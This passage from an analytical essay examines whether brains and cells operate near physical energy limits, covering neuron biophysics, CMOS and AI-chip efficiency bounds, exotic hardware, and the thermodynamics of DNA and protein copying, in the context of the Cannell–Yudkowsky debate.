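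*Energetically Optimal Action Potentials* also starts from an assumed objective, minimising the energy used by a spike of fixed height, and derives the spike's shape from it. The spike that uses the least energy comes from intense, short-lived currents and starts and ends sharply, as most spikes in the nervous system do. But action potentials in the heart have broad plateaus. Heart muscle uses even more glucose per gram than the brain, so it presumably has just as much reason to save energy, but it needs a longer signal to contract properly. Energy can therefore explain a signal's shape only after we have specified what the signal is for.

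In some models, the modellers choose part of the objective. *Efficient coding in biophysically realistic excitatory-inhibitory spiking networks* (2025) simulates 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory neurons and searches for the settings that minimise a weighted sum of coding errors and energy use. The modellers chose a weight of 70% for errors and 30% for energy. Their equations work for any positive weight on energy, and nobody has measured the weight that natural selection gives it. The model can therefore show what an efficient network looks like at the chosen weighting, but it can't show that evolution reached an optimum.

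The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made a broader version of this complaint in a 1979 paper, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. They objected that biologists treated almost every feature of an organism as an adaptation. When one adaptive explanation failed, they argued, biologists looked for another and seldom considered that the feature might be a by-product of something else.

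*The meaning of spikes from the neuron's point of view* points out that neurons often let opposing ion currents flow together, which uses a lot of energy while barely changing the voltage. It concludes that this high energy use "demonstrates the biological value of the information" that the neurons gain. Other researchers treat low energy use as a sign of good design. If both high and low energy use are signs of good design, no measurement of energy use could count against the theory that natural selection made the brain optimal.

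### Matching channels to firing rates

Hasenstaub, Otte and colleagues (2010), in *Metabolic cost as a unifying principle governing neuronal biophysics*, made predictions that could have failed. In a standard model of a spike, they varied the speed and number of ion channels and calculated the ATP used per spike and the cell's maximum firing rate. Faster potassium channels could raise that rate from 100 to 200 spikes a second while roughly doubling the energy per spike. Adding sodium channels could also double the rate, but each spike then used 20 times as much energy.

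The group then tested the model on fast-spiking cells in slices of cortex. They blocked the cells' own sodium channels with a toxin and replaced them with simulated ones using dynamic clamp, the technique Harris and colleagues used for synapses. They could then vary the sodium channels while the cells' real potassium channels kept working. Changes in the number and speed of the simulated channels affected firing rate and energy use much as they did in the model.

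If selection saves energy, fast-firing neurons should have faster potassium channels rather than just more sodium channels. Fast-spiking cells in the cortex fit this prediction. They contain ten times as much RNA for one fast potassium channel as pyramidal cells do, and their spikes don't rise significantly faster, which suggests that their sodium current is no larger.

The model also predicts that cells with faster potassium channels should have sodium channels that inactivate faster, because this reduces the overlap between the two currents. A cell can fire quickly without this match, so the need for speed alone would not explain it. Hasenstaub's group found the match in published data on 17 electric fish, whose electric organs produce regular pulses at rates that vary between fish. This is good evidence that energy use has influenced which channels evolved.

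It is weaker evidence that energy use is as low as it could be. The predictions concern only the direction of each difference, so the same pattern could appear even if every fish used twice the minimum energy. Hasenstaub and colleagues also compared their predictions with data already published by other researchers, so they had some freedom to choose which examples to discuss.

*Function and energy consumption constrain neuronal biophysics in a canonical computation* predicts the best ranges of values, instead of directions, for the shape and membrane properties of certain brainstem neurons. These neurons detect when signals from the two ears arrive together, which helps an animal locate sounds. The model's predictions come from a trade-off between performance and energy use, in which performance constrains the properties more strongly than energy does.

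### What underfed mice give up

Padamsey and colleagues studied what happens in the visual cortex when an animal has to save energy. They restricted the food of adult male mice for two to three weeks, until the mice weighed 85% of normal. Before each recording, they let the mice eat their fill so short-term hunger would not affect the results.

While the mice watched films of natural scenes, the excitatory currents at their synapses were 29% smaller than in well-fed mice. By the usual ion-counting method, the cells therefore used 29% less ATP to reverse those currents. The cells still fired as often. Their resting voltage was 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the threshold, and their electrical resistance was 22% higher, so a given current changed the voltage more.

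These adjustments also amplified random fluctuations in voltage. Many neurons in the visual cortex fire most when the animal sees lines at a particular angle. In the underfed mice, the range of angles that made a neuron fire was 32% wider. The researchers could still tell from the neurons' activity whether a mouse was seeing an outdoor scene or its home cage, but they were worse at distinguishing similar scenes.

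The mice's behaviour changed too. To escape from a water maze, they had to swim towards one striped pattern and avoid another. Underfed mice did as well as the others when the stripes differed by 10 degrees, but worse when they differed by 7.5. At 5 degrees, the two groups did not differ significantly.

The underfed mice had low levels of leptin, a hormone that fat cells release. Ten days of extra leptin restored the precision of their visual neurons even though the food restriction continued, so the neurons had not simply run out of fuel. The energy saving seems to be a regulated response to low fat reserves.

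The underfed mice's loss of precision is what one would expect of a brain near a Pareto frontier. If a well-fed mouse's cortex contained waste that it could easily cut, an underfed mouse could have cut that waste first and kept its precision. *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission* (2024) offers some theoretical support. In its simulations, a cortical area short of energy can adapt by weakening its synapses, and the paper cites these mice as an example.

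But in a few weeks a mouse can adjust its receptors, not redesign them, so the experiment compares the same kind of receptor at two settings. A better kind of synapse might save the same energy with no loss of precision, and we couldn't learn this from mice that lack such synapses.

The result also doesn't clearly extend to females. A follow-up, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2024), compared new recordings from female mice with the earlier ones from males. The researchers blocked ATP production in the visual cortex and watched a fluorescent signal of ATP levels fade. The table gives the main results for mice that had lost about 15% of their weight.

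| Measure | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the ATP signal to fall by half, well fed | 8.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| The same, underfed | 10.5 minutes | 9.7 minutes |
| Fall in preference for lines at one angle | 27% | 13% |
| Fall in leptin | 72% | 28% |

The figures imply that underfed cells used ATP about a fifth more slowly in males and about a tenth more slowly in females, but none of the changes in females was statistically significant. A larger experiment might find a small effect in females.

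The researchers point out that female mice save energy in other ways, such as by suspending reproduction. They may be right, but Gould and Lewontin worried about explanations this flexible. Both lower brain energy use in males and steadier use in females can look like adaptations to scarcity. A theory that predicted the difference beforehand would gain much more support from it.

### Circuits that do the same job with more energy

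If selection removed nearly all waste, animals' neural circuits should be efficient as well as functional. Simulations of a small circuit in crabs show that these are separate requirements. The circuit, called the pyloric network, produces a rhythm that controls stomach muscles. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* describes more than 20 million simulated versions of it with different synapse strengths and neuron properties. Widely different versions produced virtually indistinguishable activity.

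Deistler, Macke and Gonçalves (2021), in *Energy efficient network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how much energy such versions use. They used machine learning to find models of the network whose activity matched recordings from crabs. Some of these models used far more energy than others. Requiring low energy use narrowed the range of acceptable circuits, but many different ones remained. Circuits that kept working as the temperature changed did not necessarily use more energy.

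This result supports the evolutionary argument in that it suggests selection has plenty of variation to act on. But it also means that a crab could have a good stomach rhythm and still have a circuit that uses a lot of energy. Deistler and colleagues simulated the circuits, so their study doesn't show whether real crabs have efficient ones. To find out, researchers would have to measure the channels and synapses of many crabs and see whether they cluster among the low-energy solutions.

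A study of real neurons from the same group of nerve cells found less optimisation than theory had predicted. In *Sloppy morphological tuning in identified neurons of the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion* (2017), Otopalik, Goeritz and colleagues traced the branches of four types of neuron under a microscope and compared them with computer-generated trees designed to use little wiring. The real neurons did not follow the predicted pattern, and their branching varied even within a single type. The optimality model therefore failed a fair test, since its objective was set before the comparison.

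This may not apply to mammals. The crab's ganglion has only about thirty neurons, so shorter branches would save the animal almost no energy, and selection for them would be weak. A human cortex has 19 billion neurons, so a saving in each would add up to much more. Where energy matters less than performance, neurons can be very wasteful, as in the squid's giant axon. The evidence for close tuning comes mainly from neurons that use enough energy for savings to matter.

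### Limits on what selection can find

Natural selection can only favour one existing variant over another. If every small change makes an animal worse, selection will preserve the present design even if a very different one would be much better. For example, the nerve from a giraffe's brain to its larynx runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour of several metres. The route made sense in fish, whose gills lie close to the heart. As necks grew longer, lengthening the nerve a little was always easier than rerouting it.

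Evolution is also limited to materials that cells can make, and no animal grows insulated copper wires. The brain has to develop from a single cell, keep working while it grows, replace its own proteins and operate at body temperature. Each requirement can rule out a design that would use less energy, and a factory-built computer doesn't have to meet any of them.

Selection also favours animals that leave more offspring, whether or not their brains process more bits per joule. In the simulations in *Limited synapse overproduction can speed development*, neurons that settled into their final connections sooner went on to fire more often and use more energy. If growing up quickly helps an animal survive, selection could favour the faster-developing brain despite its permanently higher energy use.

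Energy scarcity only loosely limits how much energy a brain can waste. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, write that evolution eliminates organisms that chronically use more energy than they take in. That is true, but an animal with a wasteful brain can still balance its energy budget by finding more food or saving energy elsewhere in its body. Showing that the brain uses the least energy possible would require evidence that brains using less energy arose and replaced earlier ones, and that evolution did not fail to reach any design that uses even less.

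### Does a longer history mean higher efficiency?

Yudkowsky uses evolution to argue the opposite. In the passage that *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes, he treats ATP synthase as an example of what selection can perfect, because the enzyme is ancient and all of metabolism depends on it. He expects the brain, and especially the newer abilities that make up general intelligence, to be much less efficient. He thinks the brain's software reaches less than 1% of the theoretical maximum.

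Comparing the enzyme with the brain mixes two kinds of efficiency. ATP synthase's efficiency is the share of incoming energy it stores in ATP, whereas Yudkowsky compares the energy the brain uses in computing with the Landauer limit. A neuron can convert energy with little loss and still use far more than the Landauer limit to compute.

The sodium pump shows how. At a typical resting voltage of −70 millivolts, moving one sodium ion out of a neuron takes about 0.12 electronvolts, and moving one potassium ion in takes about 0.02. One pump cycle moves three sodium and two potassium ions, which takes 3 × 0.12 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.40 electronvolts. The ATP that powers the cycle provides about 0.53 electronvolts. The pump is therefore about 75% efficient, and a perfect pump would use only a quarter less energy. The rest of Yudkowsky's factor of half a million comes from the number of ions a neuron moves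 to send or process a bit.

Cannell replies to the age argument by saying that the machinery inside cells has been under selection all along. He thinks cells are already near a Pareto frontier, and neurons use the same sorts of membranes, pumps and proteins as other cells. He also denies that human intelligence required much new software. In his view, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain scaled up by evolution. It became about three times larger, and a longer childhood gave it about three times as long to learn. With some smaller adjustments, he says, this amounted to ten times as much training, which was enough for language.

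How long neurons have been evolving is poor evidence of how efficient they are. Squid and mammals share a common ancestor, so their neurons have had equally long to improve, yet the squid's giant axon wastes far more sodium than some mammalian neurons do. Even at one generation a year, 600 million years allows 600 million generations, which seems enough to adjust the number and speed of ion channels. More time would not help if small mutations could not lead to the better design.

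Yudkowsky's argument is more plausible for abilities that really are recent. If our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago, selection has had roughly 300,000 generations, at 20 years each, to work on anything uniquely human. Cannell can answer that almost nothing is uniquely human apart from scale and language. Even if he is right, an old learning method, like an old axon, is not necessarily efficient. We can't count the bits the method could do without because, as Wolpert says, nobody knows how the brain's computation works.

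The evidence gives good reason to expect that small changes to a mammalian neuron would seldom save much energy without making the animal slower, less precise or less healthy. It doesn't establish the minimum energy that machines built differently would need. Cannell explains the jet aeroplane by pointing out that engineers can use rare materials and violent manufacturing processes, while evolution has to build everything from cells that copy themselves out of common ingredients. He considers microchips the most extreme example of this freedom, but he thinks it mostly allows machines to use more power and run faster. We can't infer from evolution whether it also allows them to compute with less energy, since no animal has ever had transistors for selection to improve.

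## Can engineered hardware beat the brain per operation?

Chip makers publish how many operations their products perform per second and how much power they draw, but these figures are hard to compare with the brain's because the operations being counted are different. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers at a stated precision, whereas a synaptic operation is an internal event with no stated result.

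A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* called brains and chips "fundamentally incomparable" because a brain, unlike a chip, doesn't perform a specified number of multiplications per second. This holds even if each synaptic operation is necessary and as efficient as physics allows. The commenter guessed that a person multiplies fewer than 0.008 pairs of floating-point numbers per second. At 20 watts, that is at least 2,500 joules per multiplication. The H100, NVIDIA's 2022 graphics processor (GPU), performs about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, so it is more than 10^15 times as energy-efficient as the brain at plain arithmetic. This comparison is valid, but it isn't useful for judging how efficiently the brain thinks.

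In his report, Carlsmith handles the problem by asking how many chip operations it would take to *model* what a synapse does. The answer depends on which details matter. Cannell counts a synaptic event as one analog multiplication or as fewer than ten operations. Someone who thinks the chemistry and timing of each synapse affect the result might count a thousand. The number could also be below one if many synapses contribute nothing that a better-designed network would need.

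The table shows how much the comparison depends on this choice. It assumes a brain that uses 20 watts and a chip that performs 1.9 × 10^13 4-bit operations per joule, which is about what NVIDIA's specifications for its Rubin GPU imply. Cannell puts the brain's rate between 10^14 and 10^15 synaptic events a second.

| Chip operations per synaptic event | At 10^14 events a second | At 10^15 events a second |
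|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chip 4 times as efficient | Brain 2.6 times as efficient |
| 10 | Brain 2.6 times | Brain 26 times |
| 1,000 | Brain 260 times | Brain 2,600 times |

### Cannell's estimate for GPUs

Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* that the GPUs of 2021 were already within one to two orders of magnitude of the limits of conventional hardware. About half of a GPU's transistors switch in each cycle, roughly a billion times a second. If each switch moved a single electron at about the lowest reliable energy, he calculated, the whole chip would draw about 1 watt. Real chips drew about 100 times as much and moved a few hundred electrons per switch. But each ideal transistor would also need perhaps ten minimal segments of wire, which raises the minimum to around 10 watts and cuts the gap to about one order of magnitude.

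The estimate compares a GPU with an ideal device that does "all the same logic at the same speed and error rates", so it doesn't count any savings from doing the same multiplication with fewer transistors. The wire segments also come from his tile model, which has the problems described earlier.

Cannell then used the GPU to estimate the brain's efficiency. By his count, the two perform about the same number of operations per second, but the brain draws 10 watts and the GPU draws 300. If the GPU is one or two orders of magnitude from the limit, the brain, at thirty times the GPU's efficiency, must be close to it. This argument counts each synaptic event as about one operation. If each event counted as a thousand, the brain would be 30,000 times as efficient as the GPU and at least 300 times beyond the limit for conventional hardware. The argument therefore can't serve as independent evidence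 about the brain, because the result depends on how many operations each synaptic event is assumed to represent.

### Why ordinary transistors have a floor

Chips run at about 0.7 volts mainly to limit the current that leaks through their transistors. This current falls at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts. The limit comes from heat, because the share of electrons with enough energy to cross the barrier falls by a factor of e for each k_BT of barrier height. A tenfold drop therefore takes ln 10, or 2.3, times k_BT. Dividing by the charge of the electron gives 2.3 × 25.9 = 60 millivolts at room temperature.

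*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews how far the voltage could fall. CMOS is the standard way of building chips from pairs of complementary transistors. (Erdil is the reader who won one of the brain efficiency prizes.) The lowest voltage at which CMOS logic can switch is 2(k_BT/e) ln 2, where e is the electron's charge, or 36 millivolts. But at that voltage a transistor that is on carries only about four times as much current as one that is off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved. Simulated circuits, including a multiplier, used the least energy at around 0.2 volts, because at lower voltages leakage outweighs the energy saved on switching. The paper also cites an analysis that puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 keeps leakage down and 0.3 delivers enough current.

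Leakage matters mostly because it limits how far engineers can lower the voltage. Flat transistors once typically leaked about 10 nanoamperes each. At that rate, the 80 billion transistors in an H100 would waste 520 watts at 0.65 volts, compared with the chip's rated power of 700 watts. In the early 2000s, the industry expected leakage to use more energy than switching by the end of the decade. Engineers avoided this by building transistors with a raised fin, which lets the controlling electrode regulate the current better. By one measurement cited in the paper, 80 billion of these transistors would waste about a hundredth of a watt through leakage.

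Wires have improved much less. On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, and Ho and colleagues found no real change in industry figures from 2007 to 2022. Making a wire thinner reduces its capacitance less than it raises its resistance, so signals slow down. A better insulator between the wires could reduce capacitance by a factor of four at most, because silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, has a dielectric constant of about 4 and empty space has 1. Spreading the wires out also lowers capacitance, but it makes signals travel further. In 2004, wires accounted for about half of chips' switching energy, and their share has probably grown.

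### How far conventional chips could go

To turn this into a limit, Ho and colleagues add the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

Here Q is the heat released by one transistor switch, N the number of switches per operation, C the wire's capacitance per unit length, L the length of wire charged at each switch, and V the voltage. The paper gives each a range of values that an ideally efficient future chip might reach.

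| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Heat per switch (Q) | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation (N) | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance (C) | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre |
| Wire per switch (L) | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The range for N starts from a textbook 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at a time. The upper end allows for the circuits that control the arithmetic, which are numerous in real chips. The H100 has 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800. Much of the H100 does other work, but even if only a third of its transistors served 16-bit arithmetic, that would be about ten times as many per operation as the bare multiplier needs.

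At the logarithmic midpoint of each range, transistors use 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per operation and wires use 5.5 × 10^-17, so neither dominates. Ho and colleagues randomly sampled the ranges many times, allowing for unknown correlations. The average was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way.

To compare this with the H100, they assumed that a multiplier's energy grows with the square of its precision. A 16-bit operation then takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the limit falls to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. They interpret this as an even chance that chip efficiency will stop improving before it increases another 207-fold.

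The factor of 207 is based on informed guesses about future technology, so it is much less certain than a law of physics. It is probably generous in one respect, because the model counts short wires like those inside an arithmetic unit but omits the long-distance movement of data to and from memory. It still implies that conventional chips can improve more than Cannell estimated. The model's central figure is about twice his upper estimate and twenty times his lower one, and it starts from a newer and more efficient GPU.

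### How much of the room have chips used?

The table gives trillions (10^12) of operations per joule for recent AI chips, calculated from makers' peak rates and maximum power. It leaves out the higher rates some makers advertise that depend on skipping zeros. The figures for Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra come from NVIDIA's comparison of its chips, and those for Maia 200 come mostly from Microsoft's *Maia 200* announcement. Maia's 16-bit rate comes from heise online's *Microsoft Azure* report, as do the rates for Google's and Amazon's chips and estimates of their power.

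| Chip | Watts | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 700 | 1.4 | 2.9 | – |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | 1,200 | – | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | 1,400 | – | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Google TPU v7 | 1,000 (estimate) | 2.3 | 4.6 | – |
| Amazon Trainium 3 | 700 (estimate) | 1.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 750 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 13 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 1,800 | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19 |
| Rubin, whole 100-megawatt site | 2,500 per GPU | 1.6 | 7.0 | 14 |

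These figures are all company specifications or outside estimates, and real programs run below peak performance. The power figures are also uncertain. heise online estimates 880 watts for Maia, while Microsoft gives 750. NVIDIA calls the numbers in its June 2026 data sheet for Rubin preliminary and gives 1,800 watts only as an assumption behind some performance projections. The last row uses NVIDIA's specification for a data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, including networking and the rest of the site. This makes it a fairer comparison with the brain, because the brain's 20 watts also cover the whole organ.

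At 16 bits, progress has been slow. Rubin is about 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, and hardly better than Meta's MTIA chip, which led in 2024 with 2.1 trillion according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At 8 bits, Rubin is 3.4 times as efficient as the H100. Makers have presumably given more of each chip to the low-precision arithmetic that AI now uses. Scaling the limit by the square of the precision, as Ho and colleagues do, leaves these factors:

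| Precision | H100, factor still to gain | Rubin, factor still to gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 207 | 130 |
| 8-bit | 410 | 120 |
| 4-bit | – | 240 |

Since 2022, chips have improved by a factor of 1.6 to 3.4 at a given precision, and they are still about two orders of magnitude short of the central estimate. The nearly sevenfold jump from the H100's 8-bit rate to Rubin's 4-bit rate came partly from using shorter numbers. That source of improvement is running out. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, there is little or no room to shrink numbers below 4 bits.

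The same overview says the efficiency of leading chips improves by roughly 40% a year, which would close a 240-fold gap in about 16 years. It also says that efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, a slower rate that would close the gap in about 21 years. Until recently, buyers had little reason to pay for efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimate that running an H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of what the chip cost in 2023.

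Counting memory access makes the comparison more favourable to the brain. Fetching one bit from a memory chip takes about 5 picojoules, so fetching a 4-bit weight takes about 20. Rubin's arithmetic takes about 0.05 picojoules per operation, so the chip comes near its rated efficiency only if it uses each fetched weight in hundreds of operations. The brain's synapses store their own weights. At 10^15 events a second, the brain uses 0.02 picojoules per event, a thousand times less than a chip that fetches a weight and uses it once.

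Cannell noted in 2022 that one GPU had enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network but less than a thousandth of the memory. A thousand GPUs could hold the network and run a thousand copies of it at once. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so storing the 10^15 bits Cannell assumed would take about 430 of them, drawing about 780 kilowatts. If each synaptic event takes one chip operation, these GPUs could run 15,000 copies at peak throughput, at about 50 watts per copy. A single copy running alone would use the whole 780 kilowatts. The copies must also share the same weights, which suits a company serving one model to many customers better than a population of minds that each learn different things.

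A chip at Ho and colleagues' central estimate, with its weights stored nearby, would match the brain's efficiency if each synaptic event were equivalent to 94 operations, assuming 10^15 events a second, or 940 operations, assuming 10^14. Cannell equates each event with fewer than ten operations, which implies that conventional silicon could eventually beat the brain by a factor of at least nine and possibly several hundred. To defend the claim that silicon cannot beat the brain by much, he would have to raise his figure tenfold or more, or show that moving data will use up most of the gain. The second defense is more promising, but the energy used to move data depends on how engineers arrange memory and arithmetic, which they can change.

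### Reversible and superconducting chips

The estimate by Ho and colleagues leaves out several kinds of hardware that avoid at least one of its assumptions, including reversible chips. Connecting a wire abruptly to a fixed voltage loses ½CV² as heat, where C is now the capacitance of the whole wire. If the supply voltage rises steadily over a time T instead, the loss is about CV² × RC/T, where R is the resistance. With T a hundred times RC, the loss falls fiftyfold. But the chip is slower, and its transistors leak throughout the longer cycle, so slowing it further eventually wastes energy. The supply must also recover the charge and reuse it, usually with a resonant circuit, which also loses energy. Ho and colleagues add that designers would have to rework their circuits substantially to handle differences in signal delay.

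Vaire Computing, a start-up that hired Michael Frank, reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered part of the energy used by some simple circuits. This is the company's own account, and the chip is far from being a processor. An independent measurement of a reversible chip doing useful arithmetic, with the power supply's losses included, would settle the matter.

Superconducting logic replaces transistors with junctions between metals that carry current without resistance, usually at about 4 kelvin. The Landauer limit is about seventy times lower at this temperature than at room temperature, but a refrigerator has to move the heat back up to room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator needs (300 − 4.2)/4.2, or about 70, joules of work for each joule it removes. With that joule included, the minimum energy per erased bit is exactly the room-temperature limit. Real refrigerators need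 several hundred to a thousand joules of work for each joule removed.

Cooling therefore cancels any advantage at the Landauer limit, but today's chips use far more energy than that limit. In 2021 Christopher Ayala and colleagues at Yokohama National University described a 4-bit superconducting processor whose junctions used about 1.4 × 10^-21 joules per switch. Multiplying by a thousand for cooling gives 1.4 × 10^-18 joules. Ho and colleagues put the energy of switching a present-day logic gate at 10^-16 joules or more, so the superconducting switch is about seventy times more efficient even with cooling included. It still uses slightly more energy than the top of their range for future transistors. The processor had only about 20,000 junctions, each far larger than a modern transistor, and superconducting computers lack a dense memory that works in the cold. Cannell considers superconducting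 wires impractical for the foreseeable future, which may be right for a pocket device but is less obvious for a data centre.

### Light, analog arrays and noise

A photon loses almost no energy as it travels along a good optical fibre, so light suits long links. Sending a bit electrically from one chip to another takes 1 to 10 picojoules, according to Ho and colleagues. Cannell objects that optical parts are bulky inside a chip, because the wavelength of light is about a thousand times that of the electrons in his model.

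Light can also do the arithmetic. In 2022 Tianyu Wang and colleagues at Cornell University used a laboratory optical setup to recognise handwritten digits with about 90% accuracy while detecting, on average, less than one photon per multiplication. The light energy per multiplication was about 2.5 × 10^-19 joules, or 1.6 electronvolts, far below the 26 electronvolts that Cannell's formula gives as the minimum for a 4-bit analog multiplication. The detector added up hundreds of products before reading the total, so no single product had to be precise. A neuron adds up its synaptic inputs in much the same way, so the experiment is evidence against Cannell's ion count as well as in favour of optics. But the energy figure excludes the lasers, modulators and readout electronics, which used far more energy than the light and which a practical machine would also need.

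Analog in-memory arrays come closest to copying the synapse. Each weight is the conductance of a tiny device at the crossing of two wires. A voltage applied to the device produces a current equal to their product, and the currents from many devices add up on a shared wire. The weights never move, so no energy is spent fetching them from memory. An IBM chip with 35 million such devices, described in 2023, reached up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule on speech recognition. Digital chips are now advertised at 13 to 19 trillion at 4 bits. Those are peak rates, while IBM's figure comes from running real networks, so the comparison favors the digital chips. Still, it shows that computing like a synapse has not yet produced a large lead. Converting analog currents to digital numbers takes energy, and the stored conductances drift over time. Cannell also noted that the analog chips he reviewed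 reached their best efficiencies only at less than 4 bits.

Ordinary chips use energy to suppress thermal noise, while probabilistic hardware uses that noise to generate random samples. Some AI methods need many such samples, which a GPU has to produce by arithmetic. In a 2025 analysis, the start-up Extropic estimated that its probabilistic chip design could match a GPU on a simple benchmark of tiny clothing images with about 10,000 times less energy. The estimate comes from a model of a chip that the company had not yet built at that size. Nobody has shown that the method works for the large language models that take up most of today's AI computing.

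These machines fall outside Cannell's limit, and no physical law described so far would stop them from beating the brain by several orders of magnitude per operation. In both the superconducting processor and the Cornell experiment, one component is so efficient that the rest of the machine now uses most of the energy. A complete exotic computer that outperforms a good digital chip on a useful task, with the whole machine's energy use included, would be much stronger evidence than any of the results above.

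## Does efficient biology rule out better nanotechnology?

Yudkowsky expects an advanced AI to go beyond better chips and build tiny machines, molecule by molecule, out of diamond-like materials. In his scenario, these machines are far more capable than living cells. Cannell replies in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that cells already copy DNA and rearrange matter using close to the least possible energy. He thinks no superintelligence could do much better "unless/until they can rewrite the laws of physics".

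He would find Yudkowsky's scenario more plausible if nanotechnology made it easy to build computers a million times more efficient than the brain in the same space and with the same materials.

### What it takes to copy a molecule

Ribosomes build proteins by linking amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA specifies, a process called translation. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) compares the energy used in translation with a generalised Landauer limit. Picking the right amino acid from an even mixture of all 20 kinds takes at least k_BT ln 20, or 3.0 k_BT. The ribosome uses four ATP per amino acid, about 77 k_BT, which is 26 times the minimum. DNA has only four kinds of unit, called nucleotides, so the minimum per nucleotide is k_BT ln 4, or 1.4 k_BT. Copying one takes about 12 ATP, which is 165 times the minimum.

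Piñeros and Tlusty (2019), in *Kinetic Proofreading and the Limits of Thermodynamic Uncertainty*, use much lower figures, about 26 k_BT per amino acid and 11 k_BT per nucleotide. They seem to count only the reactions that add the new unit to the chain. Kempes and colleagues also count preparatory steps such as loading each amino acid onto its carrier molecule, which takes two of the four ATP.

| Process | Energy used (k_BT) | Minimum (k_BT) | Ratio |
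|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a nucleotide, final reactions only | 11 | 1.4 | 8 |
| Adding an amino acid, final reactions only | 26 | 3.0 | 9 |
| Adding an amino acid, with preparation | 77 | 3.0 | 26 |
| Adding a nucleotide, with preparation | 230 | 1.4 | 165 |
| Sending a bit across a blowfly synapse | 200,000 | 0.69 | 290,000 |

The minimum itself is uncertain. Kempes and colleagues leave out the entropy lost when loose units, which could be anywhere in the cell, join a chain. A rough correction that treats every unit as distinguishable would lower both ratios that include preparation to about 16. However, *An Information-Thermodynamic Accounting Framework for Planetary Biosphere Productivity* (2025) points out that an ideal, reversible copier could store the work in its product and release almost none of it as heat. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence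 and Persistence* (2026) likewise applies the usual minimum only to copying machinery that has to reset itself.

Cannell is therefore roughly right about copying, though 165 times the minimum is "near" only in a loose sense. Whole cells can be less efficient. The smallest bacteria use more than ten times as much energy as the largest for each amino acid that goes into growth, because most of the protein they make just replaces damaged protein.

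But the efficiency of copying counts against the claim that the brain is near a limit. Choosing one amino acid out of 20 takes 4.3 bits, so a ribosome uses about 18 k_BT per bit, roughly 11,000 times less than the blowfly's synapse. The ribosome has an easier task, since it adds at most about 20 amino acids a second and doesn't have to send its result anywhere. Still, the comparison shows that protein machinery can process a bit with far less energy than a neuron uses.

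### Accuracy and speed

A copying enzyme also has to avoid mistakes. A correct nucleotide binds about 5 k_BT more strongly than a wrong one (Song and Hyeon, 2020, *Thermodynamic cost, speed, fluctuations, and error reduction of biological copy machines*). If accuracy depended only on binding strength, about 0.7% of nucleotides would be wrong. Cells make far fewer errors, partly through kinetic proofreading, which John Hopfield and Jacques Ninio proposed in the 1970s. The enzyme first binds a nucleotide, and a wrong one tends to fall off. The enzyme then uses fuel to make an effectively one-way step into a second state, where a wrong nucleotide has another chance to fall off. Two independent checks that each let through 0.7% would together let through about 0.005%.

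The minimum energy required for this improvement is very small. A perfect copy of DNA carries 2 bits per nucleotide and a copy with 0.7% errors carries 1.93, so the minimum energies differ by only 0.05 k_BT per nucleotide. Each rejection uses about 20 k_BT, but the reaction rates that Piñeros and Tlusty use imply that a ribosome rejects only about three amino acids for every hundred it adds. This averages roughly 0.5 k_BT per amino acid added.

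Most of the energy drives the reaction forward. *The Interplay of Heterogeneity and Product Detachment in Templated Polymer Copying* (2024) explains why some drive is unavoidable. In its model, every possible sequence has the same chemical energy once the copy has separated from its template, so copying at equilibrium would produce random sequences. Drive beyond the minimum makes copying faster. *Many Will Enter, Few Will Win* (2025) cites measurements that put the ribosome near its maximum speed, where it makes about ten times more errors than it could at its most accurate. Selection for speed benefits a growing bacterium, but it gives no reason to expect minimal energy use.

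The result that best supports Cannell concerns how steadily an enzyme works. A law called the thermodynamic uncertainty relation sets the minimum energy needed to produce output with a given regularity. Piñeros and Tlusty found that the enzyme that copies a virus's DNA operates at only 1.3 times this bound, and the ribosome at 5.6 times. Song and Hyeon also conclude that both run close to the limit. However, the figures of 1.3 and 5.6 come from a bound that takes the energy used per unit of output as given, so an enzyme can be close to it and still use eight times the minimum energy for copying.

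### Drexler's rods

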